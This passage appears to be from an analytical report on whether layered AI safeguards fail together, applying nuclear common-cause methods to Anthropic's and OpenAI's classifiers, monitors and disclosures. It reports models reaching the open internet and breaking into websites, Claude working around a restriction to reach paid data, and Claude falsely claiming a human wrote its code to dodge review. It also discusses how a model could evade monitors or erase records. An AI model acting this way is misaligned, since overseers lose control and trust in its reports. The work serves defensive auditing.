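Lineage probably matters more between a monitor and the model it watches than between two monitors. If the monitor and the watched model come from the same base model, the watched model may be able to predict what the monitor will find suspicious from its own judgment of the action. Jha's finding that lineage made no measurable difference doesn't settle this, because it concerned partners on a panel.

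The rules in the test of agent actions have an advantage over safeguards that read the model's explanations, because they check only the action. The test rightly assumed that the agent was already compromised. But people and language models wrote the actions in advance, and no agent adjusted them after seeing which ones the rules blocked. An agent that knows the rules could look for an action that matches none of them. A permission limit doesn't have this particular weakness.

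A model has some disadvantages as an attacker. A banned outsider can open another account, but if a model makes one clumsy attempt, the developer may stop every copy of it and examine its earlier work. The model also may not know which layers are in place if its developer hasn't described them in documents that end up in its training data. These disadvantages depend on somebody noticing the attempt, so they disappear if the model can disable or edit the records.

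The nuclear practice of assuming a failure suits this case well. An auditor would assume that the model is working against its developer, count refusal training as failed, and give no credit to any layer that relies on the model's honest account of its own reasoning. The remaining layers would have to stop the harm by themselves. For an agent, they might be permission limits and a sandbox. For a model that only answers questions, they may be only a classifier and whatever human review follows it.

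## What public records show about deployed safeguards

Researchers who test combined safeguards choose both the layers and the attacks. Companies' documents describe the layers that real users face, but they rarely report how often two layers miss the same attempt. Anthropic publishes enough about its protections against chemical and biological weapons for a sample audit. Other public records show causes that can weaken several layers at once.

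### Anthropic's biology safeguards as blocks

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that restrict its help with biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists its protections against people who want help with known weapons. They are real-time classifiers, access controls for users who are exempt from the classifiers, a bug bounty program, threat intelligence, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also lists offline monitoring, which looks for misuse outside the live conversation, and refusal training, which even Anthropic's less protected models have.

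Some of these measures can't stop a request. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses and rapid response repairs them, so both improve existing layers without adding one. Parameter security only protects against theft. The layers that deal with a user's request are refusal training, the classifiers, user vetting, offline monitoring and threat intelligence.

When Fable's biology classifiers trigger a block in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model, from another line of Claude models, answers instead. Developers who use the API get a refusal by default but can turn this fallback on. When Opus answers, what the user receives depends on the safeguards around that model.

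Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the November version, sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by the newsletter writer thezvi, judged that model marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology and questioned the need for stricter biology classifiers on Fable. If the fallback model knows as much virology as the one it replaces, the switch alone adds little protection. An assessor would ask which of the blocked requests Opus 5 will answer.

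### Three pairs of layers

The table compares three pairs by the proposed AI attributes, using Anthropic's general descriptions of its safeguards and the two classifier papers by Sharma and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues. "Not disclosed" means that those descriptions don't settle the point. Anthropic's longer, partly redacted technical sections may settle some of these entries.

The activation probe and text classifier in the second pair come from the later paper's design. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a similar two-stage arrangement in Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but Fable's biology classifiers may work differently.

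| Attribute | Refusal training and text classifier | Activation probe and text classifier | Text classifier and user vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Shared: both learned to judge content | Different: a small probe and a text model | Different: a model and a manual check |
| Manufacturer | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Processing equipment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Different: a computer and a person |
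| Function | Shared: both judge content | Shared: both judge content | Different: judging content and limiting who has access |
| Life-cycle | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Signal | Shared: the text of the conversation | Different: internal states and text | Different: text and the user's identity |
| Logic | Different: training toward broad values and training on labeled examples | Different: a simple probe and a larger network | Different: a trained network and human judgment |
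| Training data | Not disclosed | Shared: the same kind of data, with the probe's labels from another Anthropic classifier | Different: vetting has no training data |

If an auditor follows the nuclear rule for blocks and counts every undisclosed entry as shared, the first pair shares seven of the eight attributes, the second shares five and the third shares two. This is a reason to expect the second pair to fail together less often than the first, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the probe and the text classifier complemented each other. Even in the first pair, the second layer was useful in Anthropic's tests, where the classifiers stopped most of what refusals missed.

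The third pair looks the most diverse but provides no defense in depth. Anthropic vets users in order to exempt them from the classifiers, so nobody has to get past both layers. An auditor should therefore check that two layers act on the same requests before comparing their attributes.

The audit also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and the fallback for biology changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 over that time. According to Help Net Security, biology blocks fell by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. That may be true if the new classifiers only stopped blocking harmless requests, but an assessor would ask for the joint miss rate before and after the change.

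### One setting that turned off two layers

For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August *Risk Report* (2026), and Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

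A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached anyone who could review them. An attribute comparison would probably have rated blocking and later review as fairly diverse, because they prevent harm in different ways and at different times. But one setting disabled both, so for this traffic they belonged to a single block.

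Another layer, the vetting of contractors, was weak at the same time. Outside vendors had done the vetting, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of them couldn't have screened out even people with basic technical training who were seeking a known weapon. The model's own refusals would have been the main remaining obstacle for such a person.

Anthropic published its February report during those eleven months. In it, Anthropic lists classifiers and offline monitoring among the protections and rates the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible. An auditor who filled in a table from the report would have credited both layers with protecting against people they didn't cover. Comparing the layers' attributes more carefully would not have corrected this error.

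To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. These numbers are reassuring, but a type of request that Claude models tend to misjudge could have gotten past both the original model and the reviewer. Human experts could estimate how much the review missed by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

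### What a nuclear assessor would still ask

A nuclear assessor would also assume particular failures and check what still works. The table does this for Anthropic's biology safeguards. Its entries are inferences from the public descriptions, and Anthropic has not published such an analysis.

| Assumed failure | Layers that would fail with it | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| The written list of forbidden content omits a hazard | Text classifier and probe, and refusals if they follow the same list | Human investigators, if something else draws their attention |
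| One setting turns off blocking and logging | Classifiers and later review | Refusals |
| Claude models misjudge one kind of request in the same way | Refusals, the Opus fallback, reviews by a Claude model and any classifier with a Claude parent | Human investigators, if something else draws their attention |
| Someone steals the model's parameters | Classifiers, user vetting, monitoring and account enforcement | Refusals, which the thief could remove by retraining the model |

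The third row depends on lineage. If Anthropic built the text classifier from a Claude model, the classifier may have the same knowledge gaps as the model it protects. The assessor would ask which model each classifier was built from, and whether the same people label examples for both the classifier and the model it protects. According to Anthropic's June card, workers from data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so the same workers could affect several layers.

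In the last row, almost everything depends on one layer. Anthropic thinks a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the parameters. It doesn't believe such attackers are currently prioritizing this. That judgment is about how often the first layer will be attacked, not whether a second layer would stop an attack.

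In the nuclear method, the assessor would then calculate the consequences of each failure and compare them with a dose limit. No equivalent limit exists for help with biological weapons, so the assessor could only identify failures that leave no layer or only a weak one.

### How OpenAI's disclosures compare

OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-6 Astra answer some of the same questions.

| Question | Anthropic's biology safeguards | OpenAI's safeguards for Astra |
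|---|---|---|
| How do the classifiers work together? | In the 2026 paper, a probe passes suspicious conversations to a text classifier | A fast classifier passes messages on sensitive topics to a reasoning model |
| What happens after a block? | An Opus model answers in Anthropic's apps, and the programming interface refuses by default | The system withholds the answer |
| How do the layers' training processes relate? | The probe learned from another classifier's labels | OpenAI trains refusals on biological misuse separately from the classifiers |
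| Who can get fuller access? | Organizations that Anthropic has vetted | Users that OpenAI has vetted |

In both companies' systems, the second classifier depends on the first. OpenAI's separate training is the more encouraging sign of independence, but only testing the classifiers on attempts that Astra's refusals missed could show that the separation worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes an internal OpenAI system that uses activation classifiers and automated investigators to monitor models as they work. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI stops the process, so the system fails safe when a reviewer is slow or absent. With Anthropic's setting, by contrast, the traffic continued and nobody received an alert.

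Besides monitoring Astra's actions and reasoning, OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before it uses a model more widely inside the company. An earlier episode shows why it might need both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access, and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring some access. This single case doesn't show how many failures went unnoticed in both testing and internal use.

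### AI models that help build their own safeguards

Both companies increasingly use their models to build and check the layers meant to control those models. An auditor would record this under life-cycle and training data, and it may be the hardest shared cause of failure to remove.

According to Anthropic's June card, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were trained partly on synthetic data from other models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists internally generated data among the company's sources. Sharma and colleagues also trained their classifiers on examples written by a language model, so the classifiers could have inherited that model's blind spots.

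According to the February report, Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 widely in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators. Anthropic also asks Claude to check some of the results. The June card and the August report each include Claude's review of Anthropic's own assessment. An auditor shouldn't count these reviews as outside checks, though they can be useful. thezvi points out that Claude raised a real concern in one of them.

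Safeguards can also share a cause of failure if the same model wrote their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports 90% for November. If these shares applied equally to all of Anthropic's software, Claude would have written both of two randomly chosen components more than 64% of the time in May and 81% of the time in November. Anthropic's figures don't cover safeguard code separately, so an auditor would need to ask how much of it Claude wrote.

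Safety layers with very different attributes still depend on ordinary software, which controls when a classifier runs, where its alerts go and whether a block takes effect. The bug that let text continue after a block in Sharma and colleagues' tests was in this kind of code, as was the setting that turned off blocking and logging. Neither record attributes the mistake to an AI model. But coding agents often made identical mistakes in Ron and colleagues' experiment, so two components written by Claude may be more likely to share a fault than two written by different people.

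Human review should catch some of these faults, if reviewers know which code needs it. The June card describes a case in which Claude, to avoid a second review, tried to claim that a human had written its code. An auditor should therefore use system records, not the model's description, to determine who wrote code.

Removing one shared cause of failure can strengthen another. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help, to improve security. This reduces the risk that a fault in one supplier's software affects Anthropic along with its other customers, but it also means that more of Anthropic's software comes from one developer and one AI model. The change would count as a loss of diversity in an attribute table, though it may well be worth it, since Anthropic has found and fixed more than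 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, and considers this crucial for its safeguards to keep up with its models' abilities. That argument is reasonable, because people can't read every action that thousands of agents take. But if one model writes the monitor, maintains the sandbox and investigates the alerts, a single flaw in that model could weaken all three.

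### Testing incidents and a shared contractor

Meta and Google have each disclosed that one of their models reached outside companies during tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. A comparison of developers would rate the two companies' safeguards as diverse because they compete, employ different teams and train different models, even though they bought part of their testing from one supplier. Similarly, nuclear plant owners can buy different brands of computer that contain the same circuit board.

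A shared contractor makes a shared cause plausible but doesn't prove it. The contractor could have made a different mistake in each test, or a developer could have given it wrong instructions. To call this a common-cause failure, an auditor would need to know whether the same faulty configuration or procedure caused both incidents, and when each company learned of it.

Anthropic reported similar incidents on July 30 and September 9. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that they "took place in third-party environments". This shows that an outside supplier was involved but doesn't identify it, so it isn't enough to connect the July disclosure to Irregular. An auditor should leave the entry blank until a company names the contractor.

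Monitoring fell short as well as containment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved break-ins at real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. A working monitor could have caught the mistake earlier.

Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. It has also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Common rules should make each test safer, but every tester will share any gap in them, so the developer's own monitoring needs to work even when testers follow the rules.

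In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the new cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organizations at their request and to avoid exposing vulnerabilities, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to check its account.

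### Why the records can't supply a joint miss rate

Company records have an advantage over experiments because they describe real layers under real conditions. No laboratory test would have included a setting that turned off two layers for eleven months. The admissions are fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing such a failure. But a company that discloses nothing may have had just as many failures, so an auditor can't rank developers by the number they report.

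Companies also choose which cases to publish. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* covers Anthropic's report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, where the company says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. One was a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic blocked it, and was suspicious partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. That clue is separate from the science, but it seems to have come from the application itself, so the applicant could have removed it by leaving out the institute.

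These records mainly contain attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose a classifier catches 900 attacks and a separate monitor covering all the same traffic catches 800, with 720 caught by both. The method ecologists use to count animals by catching them twice would estimate the total at 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000 attacks. Together the two layers caught 980, so the estimate implies that both missed 20.

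This calculation assumes that the layers catch attacks independently, which is what the auditor is trying to determine. If a common weakness let another 300 attacks past both layers, the company's records would be the same. The auditor could detect this only with information from outside the two layers, such as planted test attacks, a third kind of check or reports from victims.

Outside review has been limited too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research but not the part on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of these reports, but according to thezvi, it hadn't done so for the August report.

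### What the rules give an auditor

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template covers public datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, including the models that generated it. When two companies' models serve as separate judges, an auditor could use these summaries to look for shared training sources and ancestor models.

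The summaries would help less with two layers from one company. They cover general-purpose models, and a single-purpose classifier may not count as one. Their broad descriptions of sources probably wouldn't show whether refusal training and a classifier used the same examples of dangerous requests. They still give more detail than the training section of a typical system card. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports no meaningful change in Anthropic's training summary from earlier models.

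California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) responded with its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI applies it to the models it deploys externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. An auditor can learn from such a framework which safeguards a company promises to use, but neither the California law nor the EU summary addresses whether those safeguards fail independently of each other.

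Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find facts missing from public documents, such as a classifier's parent model or a setting that controls two layers. The audits' usefulness for assessing independence will depend on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework will examine joint failures only if the framework includes a commitment about them.

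Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further. Mathur reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees. He would also let regulators block a release, or even training, if they found the risk unacceptable. An evaluator with that access could fill in most of the blanks in the sample audit. But "independent" in these proposals means that the auditor is independent of the company, and none of the principles Mathur lists concerns how safeguards relate to one another.

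### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases, which could lead an audit to cover independence without a specific rule about it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

A safety case would make a developer state where its argument depends on independence. If the developer multiplied the miss rates of its refusals and its classifier, a reviewer could ask for evidence that the two miss independently. The developer would have to justify its claim of independence, as under the NRC's rule for diverse equipment.

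A developer also chooses the evidence in its own safety case, so the format doesn't remove the problem of selective records. A safety case helps only if a reviewer can see the underlying data and reject the argument.

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August report already resembles a safety case, with eight numbered claims. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic divides the risk into the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that its safeguards wouldn't prevent. Multiplying the three is valid only if the last number describes how the safeguards perform when the misalignment has occurred.

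Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from a severe, undetected misalignment that broadly affected the model's behavior. Thezvi objects that if the company had failed to detect such a misalignment, it probably would have failed to prevent its effects too. The objection isn't conclusive, because a sandbox can limit a model that nobody suspects, but Thezvi is right to ask how the safeguards would perform after the first check had failed.

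The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A reviewer could assume that the first claim is false, as an assessor assumes that a block has failed, and check which safeguards would still prevent harm.
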